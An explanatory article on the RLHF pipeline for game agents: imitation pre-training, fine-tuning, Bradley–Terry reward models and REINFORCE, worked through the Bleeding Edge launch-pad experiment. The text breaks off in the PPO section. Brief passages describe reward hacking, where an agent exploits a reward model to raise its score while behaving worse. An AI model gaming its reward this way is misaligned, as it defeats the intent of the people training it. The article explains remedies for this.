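# Training agents by imitation, human preferences and reinforcement learning: how the pipeline works and whether each stage is needed

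## What the pipeline is and where it came from

In machine learning, an agent is a trained system that observes an environment, such as a video game, a computer desktop or the room around a robot, and acts in it over many steps. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one way to train an agent when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. People compare pairs of attempts, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and the agent then practises until the network scores its attempts highly. Chat models made the method famous. Their developers use it late in a longer training sequence that begins with imitating an enormous body of human text. Researchers have since tried the same sequence on agents, but they disagree about how much of it an agent needs.

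### The basic terms in one example

A game character starts on a small island with a left, a middle and a right exit, and the designer wants it to leave by the left exit every time. Ten times a second, the agent receives a picture of the screen (its observation) and picks a setting for the buttons and joysticks of a gamepad (its action). *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies nearly the same problem in *Bleeding Edge*, a commercial Xbox game whose exits are pads that launch the player onto the main map.

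The policy is the function, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action given what the agent has observed so far. In symbols it is $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t-1}, \dots)$, where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. One attempt produces a trajectory, the full sequence of observations and actions. A ten-second run across the island produces a trajectory of about a hundred steps. A trajectory that comes from running the agent, rather than recording a person, is called a rollout.

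The policy does not settle the trajectory alone. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, writes the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ as a product:

$$\Pr(\tau) = \mu(s_0) \times \pi(a_0 \mid s_0) \times g(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0) \times \pi(a_1 \mid s_1) \times g(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1) \times \cdots$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment, and the island agent sees only the part shown on the screen. The factor $\mu$ is the probability of the starting state. Each $\pi$, the only factor that training can change, is the probability of the agent's choice at that step, and each $g$ is the probability of the game's reaction to that choice.

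The simplest way to train the policy is behaviour cloning. Developers collect recordings of people playing and adjust the network to give a high probability to what each person did next. The loss at each step is $-\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, \dots)$, which is 0.69 if the policy gave the player's actual action a probability of 0.5 and about 0.11 if it gave 0.9. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the same arithmetic as predicting the next word of a text. The policy learns to copy the mix of behaviour in the data, so if a third of the recorded players went left, a perfect copy goes left a third of the time. The loss does not measure whether going left was better.

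A reward is a number for how good a step or a whole trajectory was, and reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its rollouts get more reward. For the island, a programmer could give a reward of 1 for leaving by the left exit and 0 for anything else. A rule called REINFORCE then raises the probability of the actions in each rollout in proportion to the reward, so a rollout with a reward of 0 changes nothing. This is a problem for an untrained agent, which presses buttons at random and practically never reaches an exit on this island, so it has no success to reinforce. Some goals are also hard to turn into a reward. Anyone with access to the game's code can check which exit the character took, but a designer who wants an agent that "plays like a cautious veteran" can hardly program a reward for that, even though they can recognise it on sight.

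### The five stages

The pipeline answers both difficulties, with imitation for the starting point and human comparisons for the number. Jelley and colleagues divide it into five stages:

1. Imitation pre-training takes a large, unfiltered body of recorded human play and produces the base agent, which does roughly what players do, good and bad.
2. Supervised fine-tuning takes the base agent and a small set of task examples, such as clean runs to an exit, and through more behaviour cloning produces the fine-tuned agent.
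3. Preference collection takes rollouts of the fine-tuned agent and produces preference pairs, each made of two trajectories and a label that marks the preferred one.
4. Reward modelling takes the preference pairs and produces a reward model, a network that gives any trajectory a numerical score.
5. Reinforcement learning takes the fine-tuned agent and the reward model and, over many fresh rollouts, produces an agent whose behaviour scores highly.

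A coded rule can do the labelling instead of a person, which produces synthetic preferences. Before the last stage, developers can add preference fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning on the rollouts that the reward model scores highest. They can also repeat the last three stages. An agent that trains hard against a reward model may find behaviour that raises its score but is worse by the standard people intended, which is known as reward hacking. One remedy is to collect new comparisons on that behaviour and retrain the reward model. Another is a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that keeps the new policy's action probabilities close to those of an earlier policy.

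### How comparisons become a number

A comparison records only which of two trajectories someone preferred, while reinforcement learning needs a score for each. The link between them is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every trajectory has a hidden reward $r$ and that the chance of preferring trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$ is

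$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a direct run to the left exit has a reward of 3 and a meandering run has a reward of 2. The difference is 1, and $1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so people should prefer the direct run about 73% of the time. If the meandering run had a reward of 1, the difference would be 2 and people should prefer the direct run about 88% of the time.

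Developers train the reward model by finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, which amounts to minimising $-\log \sigma(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{other}))$ over all the pairs.

| Reward of A minus reward of B | Chance that people prefer A | Loss when they do prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

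In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare their model of human preferences to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Under the plain model, a large enough gap in predicted reward makes the wrong choice almost impossible. But people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate however obvious the answer is, so the team added an assumption that any response had a 10% chance of being random.

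The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to both multiplies the numerator and both terms of the denominator by $e^{100}$, which cancels, so the zero of the reward scale is arbitrary. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that pairwise comparisons therefore identify only relative rewards.

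The scale of the rewards is also partly arbitrary. Doubling every reward changes the predictions, since a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2 and the predicted probability that the higher-scoring trajectory is preferred rises from 73% to 88%. When human labels are inconsistent, the model can learn how large the gaps should be from how often the inconsistencies occur. Labels from a coded rule are always consistent, so once the network ranks every pair correctly, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up all its scores. Jelley and colleagues used such labels and had to add a penalty on large scores, then rescaled the output to lie between 0 and 1, a detail they call crucial and often overlooked. A score of 0.8 has no meaning on its own, because shifting or scaling all the scores doesn't change which of two trajectories scores higher, but the scale does affect how large a step each rollout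 causes in training.

### From Atari clips to 3D worlds

Lambert's history of learning from human judgements of behaviour begins with TAMER, a 2008 system in which people scored an agent's actions as it went along. The modern version, which uses deep learning, dates from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Their agents started untrained. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds to choose between them. A reward model trained on these choices scored each step and summed the scores over the clip, while reinforcement learning trained the agent against the latest version of that model. With 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function. The main point was to save human time. A person scoring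 all the agent's behaviour directly would have had to watch hundreds or thousands of hours of play, whereas the reward model needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

An untrained agent acts almost at random, so clips of its behaviour look much alike and an annotator can convey little by choosing between them. Even with better clips, comparisons carry only a few hundred bits of information per hour. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) therefore had the agent imitate an expert's play before annotators began comparing clips. The combination beat imitation alone in seven of nine games. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had already followed imitation with reinforcement learning in 2016, but its reward came from the rules of the game, whereas Ibarz and colleagues had to learn theirs.

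Meanwhile the method moved to text. Researchers used it in 2019 to steer the style of passages that a language model continued, and in 2020 to improve summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then fixed the order that others copied. They began with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had pre-trained on internet text, and hired about 40 contractors. Three steps followed:

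- The model imitated demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts.
- A reward model learned from rankings of the model's own answers to 33,000 prompts. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs from a single prompt.
- Reinforcement learning ran on 31,000 further prompts, with a KL penalty that tied the policy to the model from the first step.

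Because the zero point of the reward is arbitrary, the team shifted it so that the human demonstrations scored 0 on average. The resulting models were called InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. Later recipes build on the three InstructGPT steps but add to them. Lambert describes leading models in 2026 as products of many rounds of training, with a rising share of the computation going to reinforcement learning.

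The same year, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) applied the sequence to agents again in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At DeepMind, they trained an agent to carry out instructions and answer questions in a simulated 3D playhouse. The agent first learned by imitating people. Human raters then watched recordings and marked the moments when it got closer to its goal or further from it. A reward model learned from these marks, and reinforcement learning raised the agent's success rate above that of imitation alone. Jelley and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, added a stage this work lacked, a separate round of fine-tuning on a small set of task examples. They ran all five stages in a commercial game, with an agent that saw screen images and produced gamepad controls, until it took the chosen exit in nearly every attempt. A coded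 rule supplied their comparisons, so the experiment tests the pipeline itself but gives little evidence of how well it would work with the judgements of real people.

### What changes when the model acts

When the recipe is applied to agents, the prompt becomes a starting state, together with whatever the agent observed before it, and the response becomes a trajectory. The Bradley–Terry formula applies unchanged if the reward model gives one score to the whole trajectory, as it does to a whole response.

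Writing a response and playing a game differ in what happens between the start and the score. Ouyang and colleagues treated one prompt and one response as a complete episode. While the model writes that response, each new state is just the text so far plus the new word, so the factor $g$ in the trajectory formula can be ignored. A game, however, reacts to every action. The same policy can start from the same point and end up in different places, and an early mistake changes what the agent sees afterwards.

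Samples also take longer to collect for an agent than for a language model, which needs only computation to produce another answer. Modern console games often have to run in real time to draw their images, as Jelley and colleagues point out, so a thousand ten-second attempts occupy one machine for nearly three hours. Judging also takes longer, because people have to watch the attempts. Long attempts can diverge so far that comparing them makes little sense, which is why Abramson and colleagues asked for marks within a single episode. Every stage that needs fresh rollouts or human viewers is therefore slower for an agent than for a chatbot, so there is more to gain by avoiding one.

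### Four views of what an agent needs

One view is that developers should run every stage. Imitation makes the agent succeed often enough for people to compare its successes and for reinforcement learning to reinforce them. The comparisons show which kind of success people want, and reinforcement learning makes the agent achieve it reliably. Jelley and colleagues argue that no single stage would have produced their result.

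Others would train agents by imitation alone and put the effort into more or better demonstrations. Some people took a similar position on language models. Lambert recalls that the phrase "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became popular after ChatGPT's release, and considers the evidence against it obvious. That evidence comes from text, however, and may not apply to an agent with good demonstrations of a well-defined task.

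Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on preference pairs with a classification loss. It uses no separate reward model and, in its basic form, no new rollouts.

The remaining view is that agents should still be trained by reinforcement learning, but with a reward that comes from something other than human preferences, such as a game's score or a program that checks whether the task is done. For language models, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that dates from 2024, and it has become one of the main areas of new work in training them. In the island example, a few lines of code that detect the left exit would replace the human comparisons.

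## The case for every stage: imitating many players, then fine-tuning on the task

The case for the full pipeline is that each stage prepares the agent for the next. In December 2025, Jelley and colleagues recast their 2024 study as a general argument that developers should train agents like language models, with the game experiment as a proof of concept. In that experiment, the agent never reached an exit before the two imitation stages. After them, it reached one in 89% of attempts, and the team had not yet compared any pairs of rollouts.

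### A ten-second task in a commercial game

In *Bleeding Edge*, released in 2020, two teams of four players fight. Each player picks one of thirteen characters, sees that character from behind and steers the camera, so the screen shows only part of the game state. The experiment uses one map, Sky Garden, which has a main island and a smaller launch island for each team. A player starts at one of four nearby points on the launch island and leaves it by running onto one of three jump pads. A good run takes about ten seconds.

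The agent sees each screen image shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels and gets no coordinates or other information from the game's code. Each action has 16 parts: 12 buttons and the horizontal and vertical settings of two joysticks, one for walking and one for the camera. Each button is on or off and each joystick setting takes one of 11 values, which makes about 60 million possible actions at every step. An agent that picks actions at random never reaches a pad.

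The three pads throw players onto different parts of the main island, so players choose a pad according to where their opponents are. The recorded behaviour is therefore multimodal, meaning that it falls into distinct clusters, or modes. People run left, straight on or right, but hardly anyone heads for the gap between two pads. The designer in this experiment wants only one mode, the left pad in one version and the right pad in another. Jelley and colleagues chose the pads because success is easy to measure, but they are interested in a broader problem. Recordings of any popular game mix experts with novices and malicious players, and a designer will usually want an agent that plays like only some of them.

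### Pre-training on a year of play

The game's servers had saved matches as replay files, which record every controller input and let players rewatch their games. From these files the team extracted 71,940 trajectories, one for each player in a match, from 8,788 matches played between September 2020 and October 2022. The trajectories total 9,875 hours (1.12 years) of play, or roughly 355 million examples of a player's next action at ten steps a second. The team did not filter the trajectories by skill, but it dropped the steps at which a player pressed nothing.

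Pre-training minimises the behaviour-cloning loss averaged over this dataset $D$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[-\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t-1}, \dots, o_{t-31})\big]$$

The policy takes the latest 32 images as input, about three seconds of play. A longer window would give it more information about off-screen parts of the island but would take more computation. A small convolutional network turns each image into a list of 1,024 numbers, and a transformer based on the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, processes the 32 lists in order. The whole network has 103 million parameters. Training took about four days on eight graphics processors and made roughly one pass through the data.

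Nobody can train a network to output 60 million separate probabilities from this much data. The loss instead adds up a separate prediction error for each of the 16 parts of the action, so the network needs only 68 outputs: two for each button and eleven for each joystick setting. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, write out the assumption behind this for a similar agent in the same game:

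$$\pi(a_t \mid \dots) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{16} \pi(a_t^i \mid \dots)$$

When behaviour is multimodal, the approximation can produce actions that no player took. If half the players push the stick forward and left, and the other half pull it back and right, a network that predicts the two joystick settings independently will choose forward and right a quarter of the time. The damage is limited because the agent chooses again a tenth of a second later, from a new image. Once the character has started towards the left pad, the recent images show that movement, and most players who saw similar images kept going left.

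Pearce and colleagues argue that imitating all players, including bad ones, is a good start because a model must infer what a person is trying to do, and even how skilled they are, to predict their next action well. On this view, the base agent gains knowledge of the game that later training can use, however it plays before that training. It also learns to imitate bad play, since a novice's next move counts as much in the loss as an expert's.

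Jelley and colleagues then ran the base agent for 1,000 episodes, each with a character called Ninja and a starting point chosen at random from the four. An episode ended when the agent reached a pad or ran out of time. The agent reached a pad in 56% of episodes and favoured the middle one, as human players do.

### Fine-tuning on 300 good runs

For the second stage, the team picked 300 successful trajectories, 100 for each pad. All of them used Ninja, and the team cut each one off when the player reached a pad. Each run lasted about ten seconds, so the whole set was less than an hour of play. Fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training, with a learning rate a hundred times smaller so that the network changes only gently. It took less than an hour on four GPUs. The fine-tuned agent reached a pad in 89% of 1,000 episodes, up from 56% before fine-tuning, and divided its successes more evenly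 among the three pads.

The 300 runs came from the pre-training data, so fine-tuning gave the agent no new data. It improved because the team left out the other twelve characters, the wandering, and everything after the jump. The team removed all of these at once, so the experiment can't show how much each removal contributed. Some of the gain may come from practising with the character used in the test.

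A designer with a new game may not have the recordings for either stage. The *Bleeding Edge* archive is unusually rich, and *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (2026) still uses roughly 500,000 recorded sessions from it. Jelley and colleagues list the need for such data as a limitation of their method and suggest starting instead from a model trained on many similar games. Pre-training is also easier to justify if one base agent serves many tasks, but this experiment used its base agent only for reaching pads.

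### Why the agent still has no favourite pad

Because behaviour cloning copies the mix of choices in its data, neither stage gives the agent a reason to prefer the left pad. The loss even penalises a preference that the data don't contain. Treat the choice of pad as a single decision, and let $q_L$, $q_M$ and $q_R$ be the agent's probabilities of going left, middle and right. With 100 examples of each, the average loss is

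$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\big(\log q_L + \log q_M + \log q_R\big)$$

An agent that chooses each pad a third of the time has a loss of 1.10, while one that goes left 98% of the time and takes each of the others 1% of the time has a loss of 3.08, because it gives such low probability to the middle and right runs in the examples. The designer would much prefer the left-going agent, but training would push it back towards equal thirds.

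Fine-tuning did teach the agent one preference, to run straight to a pad rather than wander, because the team included only runs that did so. The team could have taught it to prefer the left pad in the same way, by keeping only the left-pad examples and dropping the other 200. But Jelley and colleagues argue that imitation alone may not be enough, because a designer may have too few clean demonstrations of the desired behaviour to train a reliable agent.

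They also considered inverse reinforcement learning, which would infer a reward from the recordings. This method assumes that the demonstrator is an expert who only attempts the desired behaviour. The full dataset violates that assumption because most of its players were not trying to do what the designer wants, and the team did not expect to have enough clean demonstrations to use instead.

A later experiment on the same 71,940 trajectories suggests that the agent lacked information about the goal. *Adapting a World Model for Trajectory Following in a 3D Game* (Bignell, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely agents could follow eight recorded routes that were not in the training data. An agent trained by plain behaviour cloning did well on only one, the route to the middle pad, where it just had to keep moving forward. Other agents received a stretch of the target recording as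 an extra input. The best of these averaged 0.86 for similarity to the recording across the eight routes, against 0.64 for plain cloning, and scored 0.99 on the left-pad route. So the recordings do contain enough to learn how to go left, but the plain agent has no input that indicates when to do so.

### What the year of recordings adds

The 300 good runs might be enough without the base agent. To check, Jelley and colleagues trained a network of the same size from scratch on only those runs, for 20,000 updates, by which point its loss appeared to have stopped falling. They tested it over 1,000 episodes, as they had the other agents.

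| Agent | Training data | Reaches some pad | Spread over the pads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | none | 0% | none |
| Base agent | 9,875 hours of unfiltered play | 56% | mostly the middle |
| Agent trained from scratch | 300 chosen runs | about 80% | uneven, left under 10% |
| Fine-tuned agent | both | 89% | fairly even, left over 30% |

The from-scratch agent failed in about 20% of episodes and the fine-tuned agent in about 10%. With 1,000 episodes each, a ten-point gap is far too large to come from chance differences between episodes. Chance in training could still explain part of it, because the comparison includes only one agent of each kind.

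On success rate alone, however, the table shows that an agent trained on less than an hour of selected play did far better than one trained on more than a year of unselected play. Using both raised the rate by about ten more points. For a designer who only needs an agent that usually gets off the island, that gain may not justify four days of training and an archive of two years of matches.

Pre-training made a bigger difference to how the agent's attempts were spread across the pads. The from-scratch agent reached the left pad in fewer than 10% of its attempts, compared with over 30% for the fine-tuned agent. The low figure surprised the team because a third of the from-scratch agent's examples went there. The difference matters in the later stages, when people compare rollouts, some of which must show what the designer wants. To collect 100 runs to the left pad, someone would have to watch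 more than 1,000 attempts by the from-scratch agent but only about 330 by the fine-tuned one.

The benefit only partly carried over to reinforcement learning, where the pre-trained agent learned to go left significantly better than the from-scratch agent of the same size but learned to go right worse. Jelley and colleagues blame the worse result on a loss of variety during fine-tuning, and warn that these results vary a lot between runs. They trained both agents' reward models on 500,000 comparisons, many more than people would normally supply, and they expect pre-training to help more with fewer comparisons.

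Jelley, Cao and colleagues offer an anecdote about what the extra data may teach. A fine-tuned agent missed its pad, ran into the wall behind it, turned round and came back to the pad. None of the 300 chosen runs contains such a recovery, because every one goes straight to a pad. Agents trained from scratch on those runs kept running into the wall. They had never seen a wall at close range, and moving forward was the most common action in their data. The project's web page, *Aligning Agents like LLMs*, shows the two behaviours side by side on video. The extra data plausibly taught the recovery, since a year of ordinary play must include many people bumping into walls and turning round. But the team calls the evidence anecdotal and doesn't report how often either kind of agent recovered, so it can't account for the ten-point gap by itself.

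### How large the network needs to be

The team also trained two smaller networks from scratch on the same 300 runs, with the same number of updates. One had 4 million parameters in four layers, and the other had 25 million in eight layers half as wide as the full model's. Both failed much more often than the 103-million-parameter network, and the smallest failed most often. One might have expected the opposite, since only a large network can memorise 300 short runs. All three learned without pre-training, so the comparison doesn't show how size affects a pre-trained agent.

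An even larger model might have done better, but the team stopped at 103 million parameters because larger networks take longer to choose each action. The agent has a tenth of a second per decision to play in real time, and slower decisions would also slow the reinforcement learning that follows.

Pearce and colleagues studied size more systematically, on up to 8.6 years of *Bleeding Edge* play from seven maps. They found that the behaviour-cloning loss falls predictably as training computation grows, much as it does for language models. For agents built like the one here, their preferred estimate is that the best network size grows about 4.6 times when computation grows tenfold. A second way of fitting the same results gives about 3 times, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

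A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better player, though. Pearce and colleagues defend using loss as a stand-in for performance by re-analysing earlier experiments on Atari games and NetHack, where loss and game score had a correlation stronger than −0.94 in every game. The demonstrations in those experiments came from highly skilled artificial players, so predicting them better meant playing better. With recordings of ordinary people, part of any improvement in loss comes from predicting their mistakes. In *Bleeding Edge* itself, Bignell and colleagues found that one of their designs had a lower training loss than two others but followed the recorded routes less well.

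### From recordings to live play

Bignell and colleagues attribute that reversal to a difference between training and testing. The network sees only recordings in training, but in the live game the recent past is whatever the agent itself has just done. Researchers call this kind of mismatch distribution shift, and Jelley and colleagues think it is the likely reason their base agent succeeded only 56% of the time.

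The paper identifies two sources of mismatch between the recordings and the test. The first is the character's appearance. The recordings feature all thirteen characters, many with costumes and other visual changes chosen by players, so the figure in the middle of the screen looks different from one trajectory to the next. The test always used Ninja with its default look. The second is the 32-image window. In a recording, a player's first steps follow an animation of the character appearing on the island, and later steps follow earlier play. In the test, the agent started with an empty window and had to choose its first actions with no history. Small errors can then accumulate, because each one takes the agent somewhere slightly less familiar.

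Distribution shift probably doesn't fully explain the base agent's failures. In some rollouts it also took roundabout routes or never reached a pad, which Jelley and colleagues describe as part of the variety of human behaviour it had learned. An agent that dawdles because some players dawdled is imitating them correctly, but it still fails the task if time runs out.

That explanation doesn't apply to the fine-tuned agent. All 300 of its examples reached a pad and used the same character as the test, yet it still failed about one time in ten, so it can't have copied those failures from the fine-tuning set. Jelley and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only on recordings also needs some training in the live game, where it has to deal with the results of its own actions.

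## The case for every stage: comparing rollouts, learning a reward and training against it

After the two imitation stages, the agent got off the launch island in 89% of attempts but did not favour any one pad. Jelley and colleagues then ranked the agent's own rollouts, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used it to train the agent by reinforcement learning in the live game for about a day. By the end, the agent took the chosen pad nearly every time. The standard procedure was enough for the left pad, but the right pad needed an extra stage because fine-tuning had removed some of the variety in the agent's behaviour that reinforcement learning depends on.

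### Ranking rollouts with a rule

The team ran the fine-tuned agent 2,400 times under the same conditions as in the earlier tests, then set aside 1,400 of these rollouts for testing and used the rest for training. Developers can raise the temperature setting to flatten the policy's probabilities, so that the agent picks unlikely actions more often. This makes rollouts more varied and so more informative to compare, but this agent's rollouts varied enough at the default temperature.

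A coded rule then compared the rollouts in place of a human judge. A rollout that reached the preferred pad beat one that reached another pad, and both beat one that reached no pad. If two rollouts ended the same way, the shorter one won. With this rule, the team could vary the number of comparisons without varying the quality of the labels. However, the experiment tests the pipeline only with consistent labels and on a goal simple enough to reward directly in code.

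The rule can compare every rollout with every other, so $M$ rollouts produce up to $M(M-1)/2$ pairs. The table shows how quickly that number grows and how long a person would need to watch both ten-second runs in every pair.

| Rollouts | Comparisons | Viewing time, pair by pair |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 105 | 35 minutes |
| 45 | 990 | 5.5 hours |
| 142 | 10,011 | 56 hours |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 116 days without a break |

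The "500,000 comparisons" used to train the study's best reward models therefore come from only 1,000 rollouts, and the 100 comparisons used for one of its smallest come from about 15. Most of the 500,000 are also redundant, because if rollout A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C under a consistent rule. The full ranking contains about 8,500 bits of information, so in principle about 8,500 well-chosen yes-or-no comparisons could recover nearly all of it.

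Jelley and colleagues suggest having human judges rank several rollouts at once, as OpenAI's contractors did with InstructGPT's answers. Ranking five rollouts gives ten comparisons, or two per rollout watched, whereas judging a single pair gives half a comparison per rollout. The team counts this as a fourfold gain in information, but the real gain is smaller because some of the comparisons can be inferred from others. A ranking of five picks out one of 120 possible orders, which is 6.9 bits, or 1.4 per rollout. A single pair gives 0.5 bits per rollout, so the gain is a little under threefold. Ranking five at once is also harder, which could lead to more mistakes.

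### A reward model built on the agent

Earlier work on agents mostly used simple reward models, usually trained from scratch. Language-model developers instead take the policy network and replace its output layer with one that produces a score, so the reward model starts with what the policy has learned about its domain. Jelley and colleagues tested whether an agent's policy network could help its reward model in the same way.

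The reward model runs the rollout through a frozen copy of the fine-tuned agent. At each step, the agent's transformer produces 1,024 numbers summarising what the agent has recently seen, which it would normally use to choose its action. A small network reduces these to 3 numbers. Another small network takes the 300 numbers from 100 steps and produces one score for the whole rollout. If a rollout lasts fewer than 100 steps, black images fill the missing steps. Training adjusts only the two small networks, which have roughly 340,000 parameters between them, compared with 103 million in the agent.

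The team trained these networks with the Bradley–Terry loss, added up over all the labelled pairs. To keep the scores from growing too large, it added an L2 penalty, which grows with the square of the quantity it restrains, with a weight of 0.1. After training, it rescaled the scores using the lowest and highest that the model gave to any training rollout:

$$\hat r_{\text{scaled}}(\tau) = \frac{\hat r(\tau) - \hat r_{\min}}{\hat r_{\max} - \hat r_{\min}}$$

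The worst training rollout then scores 0 and the best scores 1.

The team tested each reward model by checking how often it agreed with the rule on pairs of the 1,400 held-out rollouts. A model trained on about 100 comparisons agreed more than 90% of the time, and one trained on 500,000 agreed practically every time. A person could supply 100 comparisons in less than an hour.

Roughly 31% of the fine-tuned agent's rollouts reached the left pad, 58% reached another pad and 11% reached none. Two rollouts picked at random therefore end the same way about 44% of the time, and the rule then ranks them by speed alone. A reward model that identified every outcome correctly but ordered rollouts with the same outcome at random would score just under 80%. To pass 90%, the model must also have learned that shorter is better, which was probably easy because a shorter rollout contains more black images.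 Learning to tell one pad from another is more impressive, because the model did so from about 15 rollouts, of which perhaps five went left.

As a baseline, the team trained reward models that used random projections instead of the agent. An untrained linear layer mixed the pixels of each image into 512 numbers, which were fed to the same kind of small networks. These models did worse no matter how many comparisons they were trained on. Their accuracy also varied a lot, and for the right pad it fell with more data, apparently because they had learned the wrong cue.

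Jelley and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal summaries contain information that helps to predict preferences. The result supports this but doesn't isolate the effect of imitation learning. The random layer processed one image at a time and output half as many numbers as the agent's transformer, which combined up to 32 images. An untrained transformer of the same design would have been a fairer comparison.

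In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues hoped for the same benefit on Atari games but didn't get it. Their agent and reward model both had to learn to interpret the screen from scratch, and presumably needed many of the same visual features. But training became unstable when the two networks shared weights, and when the reward model started from a copy of the agent's. They also tried building the reward model on layers already trained on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. This let the reward model learn slightly more from the comparisons, but only in a few games.

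Differences in how the networks were trained may explain the conflict. The Atari agent and its reward model learned together over 500 rounds, so any weights they shared had to fit two changing objectives at once. In *Bleeding Edge*, the agent's network was frozen before the reward model started to learn, which removes that source of instability. Before the first comparisons, the Atari agent had also imitated only 10,000 to 75,000 steps of expert play, depending on the game, whereas the *Bleeding Edge* agent had learned from about 355 million, so its features were probably more useful to the reward model. The CIFAR layers were trained on many photographs, but these look little like Atari screens. Neither study tests these differences separately. Together, the results suggest that developers should build the reward model on a frozen agent that has already learned a lot about the same game.

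### Reinforcing whole rollouts

In the last stage, the fine-tuned agent played in the live game again. After each rollout, the reward model gave the rollout one score, and REINFORCE used that score to update the policy.

The rule follows from the trajectory formula, in which the probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's choices $\pi$ and the game's reactions $g$. Write $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers in the policy network. Training should raise the average reward $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau \Pr_\theta(\tau)\, \hat r(\tau)$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

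$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(\tau)\, \nabla \log \Pr\nolimits_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\hat r(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \dots)\Big]$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the game's reactions drop out because they don't depend on $\theta$. The agent can therefore learn from the game without knowing how the game works. In training, this corresponds to minimising

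$$\mathcal{L}_{RL} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \hat r(\tau) \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, \dots)\Big]$$

This is the behaviour-cloning loss with two changes. The agent imitates its own rollouts instead of recordings of people, and each rollout is weighted by its score. All of the hundred or so actions in a rollout get the same score, so if the agent bumps into a wall on its way to the left pad, REINFORCE makes the bump more likely too. The bump becomes less likely only over many rollouts, because it occurs more often in the slow, low-scoring ones.

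The scores lie mostly between 0 and 1, so REINFORCE strengthens nearly every rollout at least a little. It can still weaken bad habits, because an agent's probabilities must add up to 1. Treat the choice of pad as a single decision again, with probability $q_i$ and reward $r_i$ for pad $i$. The network computes a raw preference for each pad and converts these into probabilities. On average, REINFORCE changes the raw preference for pad $i$ in proportion to

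$$q_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j q_j r_j$$

Suppose the agent picks each of the three pads a third of the time, and the left pad gives a reward of 0.9 while the others give 0.4. The average reward $\bar r$ is 0.57, so the left pad gets a push of +0.11 and each of the others gets a push of −0.06. The agent therefore becomes more likely to pick the left pad and less likely to pick the others, even though all three rewards are positive.

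The formula also suggests why rescaling matters so much. Adding 100 to every score would leave this average push unchanged, but in any one batch it would push the agent very strongly towards whatever it happened to do, and the noise would hide the small differences between good and bad rollouts.

The agent played 9,600 ten-second episodes in batches of 16, which makes 600 updates. The episodes take a little over a day of real-time play on one machine. To preserve what the agent had learned in pre-training, the team trained only a small network, with about 1% of the agent's parameters, that turns the transformer's output into actions.

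Jelley and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned agent, but it made too little difference to keep. By contrast, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, call the penalty crucial for language models, because a model trained against a reward model without it becomes less coherent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a model can exploit the reward model while people like its answers less. Jelley and colleagues think they could do without the penalty because they trained so little of the network, which limits how far the policy can move. The short run and simple goal may also have helped, so developers who train a whole network on a harder task may still need the penalty.

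### Why the team did not use PPO

REINFORCE dates from 1992. A more elaborate method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), later became the standard choice for language models. It adds a value estimate and a limit on the size of each update. The value estimate predicts, at every step, how much reward is still to come. PPO uses it to calculate an advantage $\hat A_t$, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. An action that bumps into a wall can therefore get a negative advantage even in a rollout that ends well.

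The limit depends on the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability when the agent took it, $\rho_t = \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t)$. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

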